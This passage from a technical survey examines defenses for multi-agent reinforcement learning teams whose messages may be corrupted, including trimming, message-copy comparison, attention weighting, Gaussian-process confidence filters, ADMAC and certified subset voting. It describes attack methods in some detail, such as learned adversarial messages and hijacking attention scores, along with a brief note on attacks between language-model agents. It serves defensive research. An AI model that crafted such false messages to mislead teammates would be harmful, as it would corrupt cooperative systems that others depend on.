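Under this condition and some technical conditions on rewards and step sizes, the honest agents' critics eventually agree with probability 1. If the corrupted agents' behavior also settles down, the honest agents' policies converge to a neighborhood of a local optimum. The neighborhood grows with the differences between the honest agents' rewards. If all those rewards are the same, the neighborhood for the critics shrinks to a single point, and false messages do the critics no lasting harm.

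The proof covers linear models. For neural networks, Figura and colleagues trim the hidden layers parameter by parameter and use the projection only in the output layer. They tested this version with five agents that had to reach separate targets on a 6-by-6 grid without colliding. In each test, one agent was greedy, sent constant values, or tried to lower the others' returns. Without trimming, the cooperative agents did badly in all three cases. With H = 1, they learned nearly optimal policies, and trimming made almost no difference in a team with no attacker. This is a much better tradeoff than the median offered in the coverage task, most likely because the messages here all describe the same thing.

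No better rule can remove the remaining error entirely. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if even one agent may be corrupted and rewards differ, no algorithm can always recover the average value of the honest agents. Suppose three honest agents report rewards of 1 and a fourth agent reports 9. The right average is 3 if the fourth is honest and 1 if it is corrupted, but the messages are the same in both cases, so an algorithm cannot tell which average is right. The paper also shows that if up to f agents may be corrupted, an algorithm cannot in general guarantee that more than the number of honest agents minus f will influence the result. With eight honest agents and two corrupted ones, the rewards of two honest agents may therefore have no effect on the result.

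### Attacks on links instead of agents

Two papers from 2026 get an exact result by assuming a weaker attacker, who can only alter or block messages in transit, while all the agents are honest. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, point out that trimming causes a bias even when it removes every false message, because it makes the exchange one-sided. If agent A holds 0 and agent B holds 10, and each averages in the other's value, both get 5. If B drops A's value as extreme while A keeps B's, B stays at 10 and A gradually rises to 10.

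Their method compares copies of each message instead of trimming. A later paper, Lee and Panagou's *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adapts it to critics and policies. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbors, and the neighbors pass on what they received, so an agent gets several copies of the same message by different routes. It accepts the most common version if at least r − F copies match, where F is the largest number of transmissions the attacker can corrupt in one time step and r is greater than 2F. With F = 1 and r = 3, two copies must match. At least two of the three routes carry the true message, and a false version can appear only once.

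Every pair of agents in the network must have either at least r routes between them or at most r − 2F − 1, where a direct link counts as one route and so does each shared neighbor. The pairs with at least r routes must also connect the whole team. The gap between the two numbers stops an attacker from making agent A accept agent B's messages while B rejects A's. Lee and Panagou call this property (r, r′)-redundancy, where r′ is the lower number. Checking it takes time that grows with the cube of the number of agents, whereas nobody knows an efficient way to check robustness in general.

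With linear models and the usual conditions on learning, every agent's critic then converges almost surely to the same limit as it would without an attack. The policies converge to a stable point of the attack-free learning process. The result of Figura and colleagues, by contrast, allows a neighborhood of error.

This method requires a dense network and more traffic. Lee and Panagou build a suitable network by connecting r agents to all the others. For ten agents, this takes 24 of the 45 possible links when F = 1 and 35 when F = 2. Each agent also forwards all its neighbors' parameters at every step, so the traffic it sends can grow with the square of its number of neighbors.

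They tested the method with neural networks on ten simulated robots that had to form a circle around a landmark. The attacker added an offset to the parameters on one or two of a single robot's links. The team using the new method earned as much reward as an unattacked team, while teams using parameter-by-parameter trimming or the projection method of Figura and colleagues settled at lower rewards. The communication networks met the robustness condition that the projection method needs, so that part of the comparison was fair, but comparing copies defeats exactly this kind of attack. A compromised sender could instead give all its neighbors the same false parameters, and the whole team would accept them because every copy would match.

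## Weighting each message by its estimated reliability

A median discards a lone report whether it is true or false. A receiver can keep more information by judging each message separately and weighting it by its estimated reliability. Many communication systems already multiply messages by learned weights, but those weights measure relevance, and an attacker can raise them.

### Why attention is not a defense

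Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, split each message into a value v, which carries the content, and a signature k, which describes the agents that might need it. Receiver i computes a query q from its own memory and combines the messages like this:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the signature, 16 in the experiments, and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1. In one test, agents searched a picture for colored shapes. When agent 2 passed over something blue, agent 4, which was looking for blue, began to give agent 2's messages a high weight. Training rewarded only success at the task, and every sender was honest, so nothing in training made the weights reflect honesty.

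The sender chooses the signature and so helps set its own message's weight. Suppose eight messages all have a score q·k/√d of 0, which gives each a weight of 1/8. An attacker who raises one message's score to 6 raises its weight to 0.98 and leaves a total of 0.02 for the other seven. A plain average would have left the seven honest messages with 7/8 of the weight.

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) carried out this kind of attack on image-recognition networks, which apply the same formula to pieces of a picture. They altered a patch covering 0.5 percent of the image so that nearly all the other pieces attended to it, and the accuracy of some classifiers fell to zero. They had to target the scores directly, because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the content, and standard gradient-based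 attacks therefore tend to miss this weakness. A team that withstands a standard gradient attack could still be vulnerable, although short signatures like TarMAC's probably make the attack harder. The learned attack of Xue and colleagues reduced TarMAC's success rate even though it did not target attention in particular.

Other relevance weights have similar problems. Song and colleagues, who use symbolic messages, give more weight to observations that differ from the receiver's own because these add more information, but a false observation can easily differ too. The weights depend on a similarity score between −1 and 1, so no message can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. This limits how far one message can crowd out the rest, but it doesn't favor uncorrupted messages.

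Murimi tested whether trust can be inferred from learned communication weights. Each simulated traffic light had learned a probability of using its link to each neighbor, and one detector scored the lights only by how far these probabilities were from 0.2, the value training favored. Its average AUC was 0.467 with 25 lights and 0.340 with 100, both worse than random guessing. Reversing the score would not have fixed this, because with 25 lights the AUC was 0.719 when compromised lights inverted their queue readings but 0.289 when they were stuck on one phase.

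An attacker who can alter only a few messages also benefits when some messages influence the receiver more than others. Standen and colleagues ranked messages by how strongly small changes to them would affect the receiver's decision, then altered the highest-ranked ones. In one predator-prey game, this reduced the return from 35.6 to 17.1, while the same attack on randomly chosen messages reduced it to 20.8. The difference was often smaller in other games, and neither of the communication methods they attacked used attention.

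### Checking messages against each other

Mitchell and colleagues calculate weights meant to measure honesty. Their filter relies on agents close to each other observing overlapping parts of the world, which should make the agents' honest messages related in predictable ways.

Each sender compresses its observation with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data so that it can be rebuilt. The message consists of a mean and a standard deviation for each compressed feature. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, then predicts how the messages should be related. Here, each function maps a position to the features an agent would observe there. For any set of positions, the Gaussian process gives a joint normal distribution over the features. A network learns from honest agents' data how the correlations depend on the agents' relative positions, so the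 receiver must know where its teammates are.

The filter compares three hypotheses about each sender:

- *Truth*: the sender's features come from the joint distribution, so they should fit the other honest messages.
- *Plausible lie*: the features describe something an agent could observe, but have no connection to the sender's actual surroundings.
- *Implausible lie*: the features may be anything, including values that no real observation would produce.

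Whether one message looks honest depends on which of the others are honest, so the filter compares combinations of hypotheses for the whole neighborhood. If at most one of six agents may be lying, there are 13 combinations: all six are honest, or one of the six is telling one of the two kinds of lie. Bayes' theorem turns the prior probability of each combination h, and how well it fits the messages, into a posterior probability. Receiver i's confidence in sender j is the total probability of the combinations in which j is honest:

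cᵢ(j) = Σ P(h | messages, positions), summed over every h in which j is truthful.

Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that there is only one feature, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the receiver's own value is 1. A nearby teammate's honest value has a correlation of 0.9 with the receiver's, so it should be around 0.9, with a variance of 0.19. The receiver considers only two hypotheses, that the message is true or that it is a plausible lie, and starts with a confidence of 0.9 that it is true. If the teammate sends 0.8, confidence rises to 0.97. If it sends −1, confidence falls to 0.003. If a distant teammate's honest value has no correlation with the receiver's, the message has the same distribution under both hypotheses, so confidence stays at 0.9 whatever the teammate sends.

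The receiver multiplies each message's contribution to its usual sum by the confidence. These weights do not have to add up to 1, so a high score for one message does not lower the weights of the others. Unlike the filter of Xue and colleagues, this one needs no examples of false messages. Mitchell and colleagues only adjusted the prior probabilities until the average confidence in an honest sender was 0.9.

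### How well the confidence weights work

In the task of telling airplanes from cars, the weights helped against every type of attacker and did not reduce accuracy when there was no attacker.

| Accuracy | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.502 | 0.549 | – |
| Confidence weights | 0.762 | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.635 |

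The cautious attacker in this table is the one that learned to get past the filter that checked each message's plausibility separately. It reduced accuracy to 0.540 with that filter, but only to 0.735 with the Gaussian process. The difference shows the value of comparing messages, because this attacker had learned to make its messages individually plausible but not consistent with the other agents' observations.

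The omniscient attacker often got past the Gaussian-process filter, which removed only 15 percent of the extra error the attacker caused (measured by the classifier's training loss). Most of the protection came from forcing the attacker to keep its messages close to honest ones, which limited the damage they could do. The naive attacker increased an unprotected team's loss by 578 percent, while the omniscient attacker would have increased it by only 34 percent. With the filter in place, the omniscient attacker increased the team's loss by 29 percent.

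The filter also needs a limit on the number of liars it considers possible. Mitchell and colleagues varied this limit and the true number of cautious attackers in a team of eight, with these accuracies:

| Attackers present | Limit of 1 | Limit of 2 | Limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.746 | 0.751 |
| 2 | 0.578 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.536 | 0.707 |

With two attackers and a limit of one, accuracy fell to 0.578. Setting the limit too high lowered accuracy by at most about two points, so a designer who is unsure should set it high. But the computation grows quickly with the limit. With eight agents, there are 17 combinations for a limit of one and 577 for a limit of three.

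By step 58 of the coverage task, a team with a naive attacker had covered 64 percent as much ground as normal. With confidence weights, the team covered 92 percent as much. Each cooperative agent covered nearly as much as usual (11.3 percent of the area, against 11.7), and most of the remaining gap came from the attacker covering less than a cooperative teammate would have.

Against an omniscient attacker, the team covered 80 percent of the normal amount, but this figure overstates the defense's success because it includes the 15.1 percent of the area that the attacker covered for itself. The cooperative agents covered only 8.3 percent each, about the same as with the median and not much more than with all messages turned off. Unlike the median, the weights barely reduce the performance of a team with no attacker. A stronger attack may also have been possible, because the attacker trained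 against a version of the filter that compared messages from the whole team, which made deception harder.

### Weighting the effect on the decision

Yu and colleagues judge a message by the action it favors. In their system, ADMAC (Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication), a message can influence the receiver only through a list of preferences with one number for each possible action. Receiver i adds up these lists and converts the total into probabilities:

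vᵢ = B(hᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢ(mⱼ) M(oᵢ, mⱼ), over all senders j ≠ i

pᵢ[k] = exp(vᵢ[k]) / Σₗ exp(vᵢ[l])

The network B computes preferences from hᵢ, the receiver's memory of its own observations. The network M computes preferences from the current observation oᵢ and one message mⱼ. A third network, the reliability estimator, computes the weight wᵢ(mⱼ), and pᵢ[k] is the probability of choosing action k.

For example, suppose the receiver's own preferences for going left, going right and staying put are (1, 0, 0), and a message adds (0, 3, 0) before weighting. With a weight of 1, the total is (1, 3, 0), and the probability of going right is 0.84. With a weight of 0.1, the total is (1, 0.3, 0), and that probability falls to 0.27.

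Yu and colleagues prove that increasing a message's weight always makes the action it favors most more likely and the action it favors least less likely. Let a[k] be the total preference for action k without the message, b[k] the message's own preference for it, and k* the action with the largest b. Dividing the top and bottom of the probability by its numerator gives

p[k*] = 1 / Σₖ exp(a[k] − a[k*]) · exp(w(b[k] − b[k*])).

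The difference b[k] − b[k*] is never positive, so increasing w shrinks each term in the sum or leaves it unchanged. This raises p[k*], unless the message gives every action the same b, in which case w has no effect. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the probability of the action with the smallest b falls.

This property ensures that a low weight weakens a message, which would be hard to ensure if all the messages entered one large network together. But it does not limit how large the preferences can be, so it isn't a certificate. A message with a preference of 30 and a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as one with a preference of 3 and a weight of 1. The defense also depends on the estimator giving corrupted messages low weights.

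### Teaching the estimator what to accept

The estimator needs labeled examples, and Yu and colleagues label messages by usefulness. They define the best action as the one the receiver would most likely choose without an attack. A message counts as reliable if the preference it encodes for the best action is above its average preference over all actions. The label doesn't depend on whether the message was altered, so an altered message can be labeled reliable and an honest one unreliable.

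This rule can count a harmful message as reliable. Suppose the best action is to go left, and a false message has preferences (1.5, 3, −3). The average is 0.5, so the message counts as reliable. But adding it to the receiver's own preferences of (1, 0, 0) gives (2.5, 3, −3), and the receiver will most likely go right. Even an estimator that made no mistakes would give this message full weight.

Training has three stages:

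1. The agents learn to communicate and act without any attacks, with every weight fixed at 1.
2. The trained agents play more episodes while Yu and colleagues replace some messages with random numbers and alter others in the direction that most reduces the probability of the best action. They label every message, altered or not, and collect about 300,000 examples. The agents never carry out decisions based on the altered messages.
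3. The estimator learns to predict the label from the message, the receiver's observation and its memory. The probability it gives to "reliable" becomes the weight.

The policy is already fixed when the attacks begin, so the agents don't learn to ignore messages in general, as they might if they were trained under attack. Like other trained detectors, though, the estimator is limited by its training examples, which come from only two kinds of attack.

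### Tests on three tasks

Yu and colleagues compared ADMAC with TarMAC, adversarial training, and Sun and colleagues' ablated message ensemble, which acts on the consensus from several subsets of the messages. The tasks, each with five agents, were a version of FoodCollector, a predator-prey game, and Treasure Hunt. In the predator-prey game, all the agents had to reach one fixed prey on a 10-by-10 grid, but each could see no farther than one cell away. In Treasure Hunt, each agent knew where its own treasure was but could not collect it, so it had to direct a teammate there.

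The attacker altered each message with a probability p, which varied between tests. It used four methods that were not in the estimator's training data:

- adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to message values between −1 and 1;
- trying ten random messages and sending the most harmful one;
- moving every value in the message by 1 in the more harmful direction;
- making five such moves of 0.3, recalculating the direction each time.

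The last three were designed to make the receiver's best action less likely. For each method and task, Yu and colleagues trained five models and measured how many steps the team needed to finish, averaged over 500 episodes.

ADMAC had the best overall results. Random noise was the weakest attack. Adversarial training needed fewer steps than TarMAC under strong attacks, but slightly more when there was no attack. The ensemble offered some protection, but it performed poorly enough without attacks to worsen its overall results. ADMAC still performed well when no message was corrupted, and even finished the predator-prey game faster than TarMAC. Yu and colleagues attribute this advantage to the way ADMAC adds up preferences.

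The ensemble needs a majority of its incoming messages to be honest. With only four incoming messages, an attack at p = 0.3 breaks that condition on about 35 percent of steps, so the results under attack are a poor guide to how the ensemble would perform when the condition holds. This doesn't explain its poor performance without an attack. Yu and colleagues also give no baseline without communication.

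It is less clear whether ADMAC would withstand an adaptive attacker. Yu and colleagues do not say whether the attacks accounted for the estimator's weights as well as the policy. If the attacks accounted only for the policy, the attacker was optimizing against a team that accepted every message at full weight. Training an attacker against the finished estimator, as Xue and colleagues did with their filter, would settle the question.

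In a further experiment at p = 0.3, Yu and colleagues tested the method without the estimator and with an ideal estimator that always gave the correct label. Adding up preferences without an estimator did not hurt clean performance and sometimes gave a little protection. The real estimator gave considerably more protection, especially against attacks designed to do harm, and the ideal one gave the most. The gap between the two estimators was smaller where the real one classified messages more accurately.

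Yu and colleagues reasonably take this as support for their labels, but the ideal estimator uses information that no real receiver has. A label depends on the best action, so weights that are always correct also give the receiver information about which action is best. Some of the gap comes from this information, so better training could not close it completely.

### What a receiver cannot check

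Both methods can check a message only against information the receiver already has. In the Gaussian-process example, the distant teammate's message could not change the receiver's confidence because the message was unrelated to any information the receiver had.

Reliability weights handle a lone report better than a median does, because a well-calibrated filter can keep the report at nearly full weight if no other message contradicts it. But a false report that nobody can contradict gets the same weight. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages are likely to carry unique information. Their attacks probably understate the problem, because none had to produce a message that an honest sender could have sent. An estimator can learn to recognize unusual combinations of numbers, but a false treasure location in the usual format has far fewer signs of corruption.

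*To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes a similar pattern for A-Trust, an attention-based method of scoring messages between language-model agents. A-Trust works best when a malicious message contains clear factual errors, incoherent reasoning or irrelevant content, and less well when the message is subtle and well formed. According to the paper, subtle messages usually do limited harm. This matches the image task, where the omniscient attacker did less damage because it had to imitate honest messages. But a false report of something only the sender could have seen can look normal and still send a teammate to the wrong place.

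A receiver can also judge a sender's reliability by its actions. In Piazza and Behzadan (2023), *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, agents share their observations directly. The receiver uses its own policy to work out what it would have done in the sender's place, then compares this with what the sender did. Trust starts at 1, rises with consistent actions and falls with inconsistent ones. In the coverage task, with three cooperative agents and one self-interested one, this method did about as well as a simple autoencoder-based filter. After the cooperative agents retrained and changed their messages, the filter stopped working, while the new method did as well as before. However, receivers distrusted honest agents more often than they trusted the dishonest one, and the method requires all the cooperative agents to share a policy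 or know each other's. An attacker could also send only false observations that would justify the action it already planned to take.

Evidence of a message's reliability can also come from how it was transmitted rather than what it says. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), each transmission comes with a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether its sender is trustworthy. A single estimate can be wrong, so each robot weights a neighbor using the whole history of estimates for that neighbor. The aim is to eventually give every honest neighbor its normal weight and every malicious one none. Such estimates could come from radio signals. Mitchell and colleagues note that the strength of a signal from different directions can contradict the location its sender reports. This could expose a sender that reports a false location, even when no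 other agent can check the content of its message. It would not help against an agent that reports its true location and lies only about what it has seen.

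## Voting over subsets of messages: the ablated message ensemble

An attacker who knows how a filter or a reliability estimator scores messages can write false messages that score well. The ablated message ensemble doesn't score messages. Instead, the receiver works out which action it would take based on each of many small subsets of its messages, then takes the most common action. A false message can affect only the subsets that contain it, so the receiver can calculate how many votes could change under an assumed limit on the number of false messages. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*, use this number to prove guarantees that hold whatever the false messages contain.

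### One policy for every subset

A message subset is a selection of k of the N−1 incoming messages. The designer chooses k, and the policy learns from one random subset at a time. At each training step:

1. The receiver gets all N−1 messages and draws k of them at random.
2. The policy chooses an action from the receiver's own history and those k messages.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO, updates the policy.

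Training involves no attacker and takes no more computation than training an ordinary policy. All messages should have the same format, because the policy must be able to use any k of them in any order.

Once training is over, the receiver applies this one policy to every possible subset. The number of subsets is

binom(N−1, k) = (N−1)! / (k! (N−1−k)!),

which is 28 for nine agents and k = 2. The receiver therefore runs the network 28 times per step and gets 28 proposed actions. If it chooses from a fixed list of actions, each proposal counts as one vote and the action with the most votes wins. If actions are continuous, such as an acceleration in two dimensions, the receiver takes the median of the proposals in each dimension. When k = N−1, there is only one subset and the method is the same as having no defense.

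Voting over subsets comes from image classification, where Levine and Feizi had a classifier vote over many copies of a picture, each with most of the pixels removed. Their guarantee covers a single decision and holds only with high probability. Sun, Zheng and colleagues point out in a shorter workshop paper on the ensemble, *Certifiably Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Communication*, that such a guarantee weakens over a long series of decisions. If each decision independently had a 99 percent chance of being safe, all 200 steps of a FoodCollector game would be safe only about 13 percent of the time. The ensemble avoids this by counting every subset, so its guarantee for each step involves no probability.

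### How many votes an attacker can reach

A clean subset contains no corrupted message, and a tainted subset contains at least one. If the attacker corrupts C messages, then N−1−C remain honest, and every clean subset is a selection from those. The number of tainted subsets is therefore

T = binom(N−1, k) − binom(N−1−C, k).

If the winning action has more than T votes, at least one of them must come from a clean subset, because only T subsets are tainted. This argument is the full proof for discrete actions, and it requires no assumption about how the attacker writes the false messages or how the policy reacts to them.

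With nine agents, two corrupted messages and k = 2, there are 28 pairs of messages. Six messages are honest, so 15 pairs are clean and the other 13 are tainted. An action needs 14 votes to be certified. If all 13 tainted pairs vote against it, at least 14 of the 15 clean pairs must vote for it. The table shows four possible votes, with invented numbers.

| 15 clean pairs | 13 tainted pairs | Winner | Certificate |
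|---|---|---|---|
| 15 north | 13 east | North, 15 votes | Yes |
| 12 north, 3 northwest | 13 east | East, 13 votes | No |
| 9 north, 6 northwest | 10 north, 3 east | North, 19 votes | Yes |
| 8 north, 6 northwest, 1 east | 13 east | East, 14 votes | Yes |

In the second row, the attacker wins because three clean pairs lead to a slightly different direction. The fourth row shows how weak the certificate's guarantee is. The attacker gets the action it wants, but the certificate still holds because one clean pair also leads to east. Sun and colleagues call an action benign if any clean subset leads to it, reasoning that a well-trained policy acting on clean messages should rarely choose badly.

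The receiver can check for a certificate at every step by counting the votes and comparing the result with T, without knowing which messages are false. It does have to assume a limit, C, on the number of corrupted channels, and *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023), which introduced CroMAC, criticizes defenses that rely on such a limit.

An action without a certificate can still be good. The limit T allows for the worst case, in which every tainted subset votes for the same harmful action. But 12 of the 13 tainted pairs in this example also contain an honest message, so to cause this the attacker has to find false messages that override whichever honest message is paired with them.

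How often the winner has enough votes depends on the task. Clean subsets usually agree when one direction is clearly best, but they can easily split when several are about equally good. A designer can measure this agreement during training and train the policy and the messages to increase it.

### Taking the median of continuous actions

Two proposed accelerations are almost never exactly equal, so counting votes would not work for continuous actions. The median works if the clean subsets outnumber the tainted ones:

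binom(N−1−C, k) > ½ binom(N−1, k).

Under this condition, each coordinate of the chosen action lies within the range of values that clean subsets proposed for it. For example, with nine agents and 28 proposals, the median is the midpoint between the 14th and 15th values in ascending order. Only 13 values come from tainted pairs, so there is at least one clean value among the 14 lowest and another among the 14 highest. The 14th value is therefore at least the lowest clean value, and the 15th is at most the highest clean value, so their midpoint lies within the clean range.

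This condition depends only on N, C and k, so a designer can check it before deployment. Whether it holds doesn't change from step to step or with how much the clean subsets disagree. But the more they disagree, the more the attacker can influence the result, as with a median of messages.

Sun and colleagues give the example of a car. If some honest messages suggest driving at 40 miles per hour and others suggest 50, 45 should also be safe. They acknowledge that an action between two safe ones can be dangerous. For instance, if some clean subsets favor passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median could send the agent straight into it.

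### How large a subset can be

A larger subset gives the policy more information but is more likely to contain a false message. The next table shows which combinations leave the clean subsets in the majority.

| Agents | Corrupted messages | k | All subsets | Clean subsets | Clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 56 | 35 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 70 | 35 | No |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 15 | Yes |
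| 9 | 2 | 3 | 56 | 20 | No |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 28 | 10 | No |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 36 | 21 | Yes |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 36 | 10 | No |

Subsets of one message satisfy the condition whenever fewer than half the messages are false, because each clean subset is then a single honest message. With ten agents and four corrupted messages, only k = 1 works. However, a policy with k = 1 never receives two messages together. If one teammate knew a target's row in a grid and another knew its column, no subset would reveal the target's position.

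For discrete actions too, the honest messages alone are enough for a certificate only if a majority of the subsets are clean. With nine agents, two corrupted messages and k = 3, 36 subsets are tainted, so the winning action needs 37 votes to be certified. Even if all 20 clean subsets agree, at least 17 tainted ones must vote the same way.

Larger teams can use larger subsets. The share of subsets that are clean is

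[(N−1−k)(N−2−k) … (N−C−k)] / [(N−1)(N−2) … (N−C)],

which is close to (1 − k/(N−1))^C when the team is large. Each subset can then hold just under half the messages if one is corrupted, about 29 percent if two are, and about 21 percent if three are. For 30 agents and three corrupted messages, the largest k that works is 5. That gives 118,755 subsets, too many for most receivers to process at every step. A receiver can vote over a random sample of them instead, but then the guarantee usually holds only with a certain probability.

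### From one action to the whole return

A guarantee about single actions is most useful if it also limits how much return the agent can lose. Sun and colleagues prove such a limit for each kind of action, assuming the other agents' policies stay fixed.

For discrete actions, the winner must have more than T votes at every step. Each action the receiver takes under attack is then one that some clean subset would also have led to. Now consider the same policy without an attacker or a vote, acting on one random subset at each step. By chance, it could draw exactly those clean subsets and take exactly the same actions. Every game that can happen under attack can therefore also happen without one, so

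lowest return of the ensemble under attack ≥ lowest return of the policy on random subsets without an attack.

One version of the paper also requires most subsets to be clean, but the argument holds without this condition. Both sides of the inequality refer to the worst possible game rather than the average one. If a policy usually earns about −30 in FoodCollector but occasionally draws subsets so unhelpful that it never finds its food, the guarantee is no better than −100. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the right-hand side by running the policy without attackers, but these runs can miss a rare bad game.

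For continuous actions, the clean subsets must be in the majority, and the result also depends on how much the choice of action matters within the clean range. Two numbers measure this:

- ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the clean range, over all states.
- ε_P is the largest difference between the next-state probabilities that two such actions produce, measured by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states.

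Let V be the expected return of the policy on random clean subsets, and V_max the largest size that any expected return can have. From every state, the ensemble's expected return under attack is at least

V − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

To derive this, let Δ be the largest gap, over all states, between the two expected returns. On the first step, the two policies may choose different actions within the clean range, which changes the immediate reward by at most ε_R. It also changes the probabilities of the next states, which costs at most V_max ε_P in later return. From the next state onward, the gap is again at most Δ. The later terms count for a factor of γ less, so

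Δ ≤ ε_R + γ(Δ + V_max ε_P),

and solving for Δ gives the bound. With invented values of γ = 0.99, V_max = 50, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_P = 0.001, the guaranteed return is about 6 below the clean one. The division by 1 − γ multiplies small differences at each step by 100, so the bound is useful only if the clean subsets nearly agree or if their differences hardly affect what happens next.

### The three tasks and the attackers

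Sun and colleagues tested the ensemble on tasks with different kinds of messages.

| Task | Agents | Each message contains | Each agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodCollector | 9 | The sender's location and its distance to the food | Where to move |
| InventoryManager | 10 | The demand the sender saw for three products | How much to restock |
| MNIST | 9 | 32 numbers from a trained network | Where to look, then which digit it is |

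FoodCollector has two versions, one with nine discrete moves and one with continuous acceleration. In InventoryManager, the agents are distributors of the same three products. At each of 50 steps, 300 buyers each ask a random distributor for a product, so each distributor sees only about a tenth of the demand. Its penalty grows with the difference between its stock and the requests it receives. In the MNIST task, the agents have five steps to identify a handwritten digit in a 28-by-28-pixel image. Each agent sees a 5-by-5-pixel patch and moves five pixels per step.

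All tests used k = 2, the largest subset size for which most subsets contain no corrupted message when two messages are corrupted in a team of nine or ten. In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, the attacker targeted one receiver, and the reported return is that receiver's own. This is a harsher test for the receiver than an attack aimed at the whole team.

The simplest attacks followed fixed rules. In FoodCollector, the attacker set each number in a message to 1 or −1 at random. In InventoryManager, it shuffled the demand figures among the products, swapped the highest figures with the lowest, or reflected each figure around the average. The altered messages in InventoryManager still look like ordinary demand figures.

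The stronger attacker was a network trained to reduce the receiver's return. In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, it learned with PPO, using the negative of the receiver's reward as its own. Sun and colleagues treat this as a worst-case attack because the optimal solution to this kind of reinforcement learning problem is the most harmful attack possible. The trained attacker was probably weaker than that, because it chose its messages from its own observations, without seeing the receiver's, and PPO can miss stronger attacks.

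They compared the ensemble with an ordinary policy with no defense and with adversarial training, in which they alternated between training the receiver against two learned attackers and training the attackers against the receiver. They averaged each method's results over five random seeds.

### What happened under attack

With one or two corrupted messages, the ensemble earned about as much as it did without an attack, as the theory predicts. The undefended policy lost a large part of its return, and under the learned attack it sometimes did worse than agents trained without communication. Adversarial training was no better than the undefended policy overall, and it also sometimes did worse than training without communication. Sun and colleagues suspect that the receiver could not adapt because the false messages differed so much from honest ones and could come from any of several senders.

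The ensemble also did better than both alternatives with three corrupted messages, although the clean pairs are then in the minority. In a team of nine, there are 10 clean pairs and 18 tainted ones, but only three of the tainted pairs consist entirely of false messages. The other 15 contain one true message and one false one. To win the vote, the attacker has to mislead the policy into choosing the same action on many of these mixed pairs. That requirement probably explains much of the robustness beyond the guarantee, but an attacker that found messages that did this could still take control.

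Results were similar on the MNIST task, where messages were learned and the attacker could replace them with any values between −3 and 3. The learned attack greatly reduced the precision and recall of the undefended and adversarially trained teams but affected the ensemble much less. Random messages did less harm. The undefended team tolerated a few but became much less accurate when six of the eight messages were random, while the ensemble still performed well.

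With six false messages, only one of the 28 pairs is clean, so a majority of clean votes can't explain this result. Random messages probably push different pairs toward different actions, so no harmful action gets many votes. The agents also average their predictions at the end, which may cancel some of the remaining errors. The result covers only random noise, and six coordinated attackers would be a much harder test.

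Using random subsets of messages gives some protection even without the vote. In discrete FoodCollector, a receiver that acted on a single random pair of messages at each step did much better under attack than the undefended policy. When two messages are corrupted, 54 percent of pairs contain neither. A policy that trains on random pairs may also learn to depend less on any one message.

The method does not depend on PPO. Sun and colleagues also combined it with QMIX, another multi-agent learning algorithm, in discrete FoodCollector, and the team with the ensemble was again much more robust than the team without it.

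### What changes with k

Sun and colleagues also varied k in tests where the attack corrupted two messages. As k rose, the ensemble's reward increased without an attack and decreased under attack. They consider k = 2 a good compromise. At larger values the guarantee no longer held, but the ensemble was still more robust than the undefended policy.

The counts for a receiver with eight incoming messages help to explain this pattern.

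| k | All subsets | Subsets containing one given message | Subsets containing at least one of two given messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 (13%) | 2 (25%) |
| 2 | 28 | 7 (25%) | 13 (46%) |
| 3 | 56 | 21 (38%) | 36 (64%) |
| 4 | 70 | 35 (50%) | 55 (79%) |
| 6 | 28 | 21 (75%) | 27 (96%) |
| 8 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |

A value of k that keeps two false messages out of most subsets also keeps out two true ones. Suppose one teammate has found the blue agent's food and the other seven have nothing to report. With k = 2, the true report is in only seven of the 28 pairs. If the policy gives the same answer for all of the other 21, they outvote the seven that include the report. Like a median of messages, the vote can therefore lose information that only one teammate has.

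The ensemble still benefited from communication in FoodCollector, perhaps because reports accumulate. The receiver stores messages from earlier steps, and other teammates may find the same food later. Once three teammates have reported it, 18 of the 28 pairs of messages contain at least one of the reports. A single report can also win the vote if the pairs without it split their votes among several directions. Clean performance will be worse in tasks where useful information rarely repeats, which may partly explain why Yu and colleagues found it poor in their tests.

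InventoryManager suits the method much better because every message describes a sample of the same demand. A receiver alone sees about 30 buyers per step. Two teammates' reports raise this to about 90, and all nine would raise it to 300. The typical sampling error is about 1.8 times as large with two reports as with all nine, and 3.2 times as large if the receiver ignores messages. Combining many pairs should reduce the error further, so the vote loses relatively little accuracy.

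### Removing suspects before the vote

If the receiver could identify some of the false messages first, it could safely use larger subsets. Sun and colleagues propose doing this by comparing actions. They train a policy with k = 1, compute the action aⱼ that each message leads to by itself, and measure how far it is from the median of those actions:

βⱼ = ‖aⱼ − median(a₁, a₂, …)‖₁,

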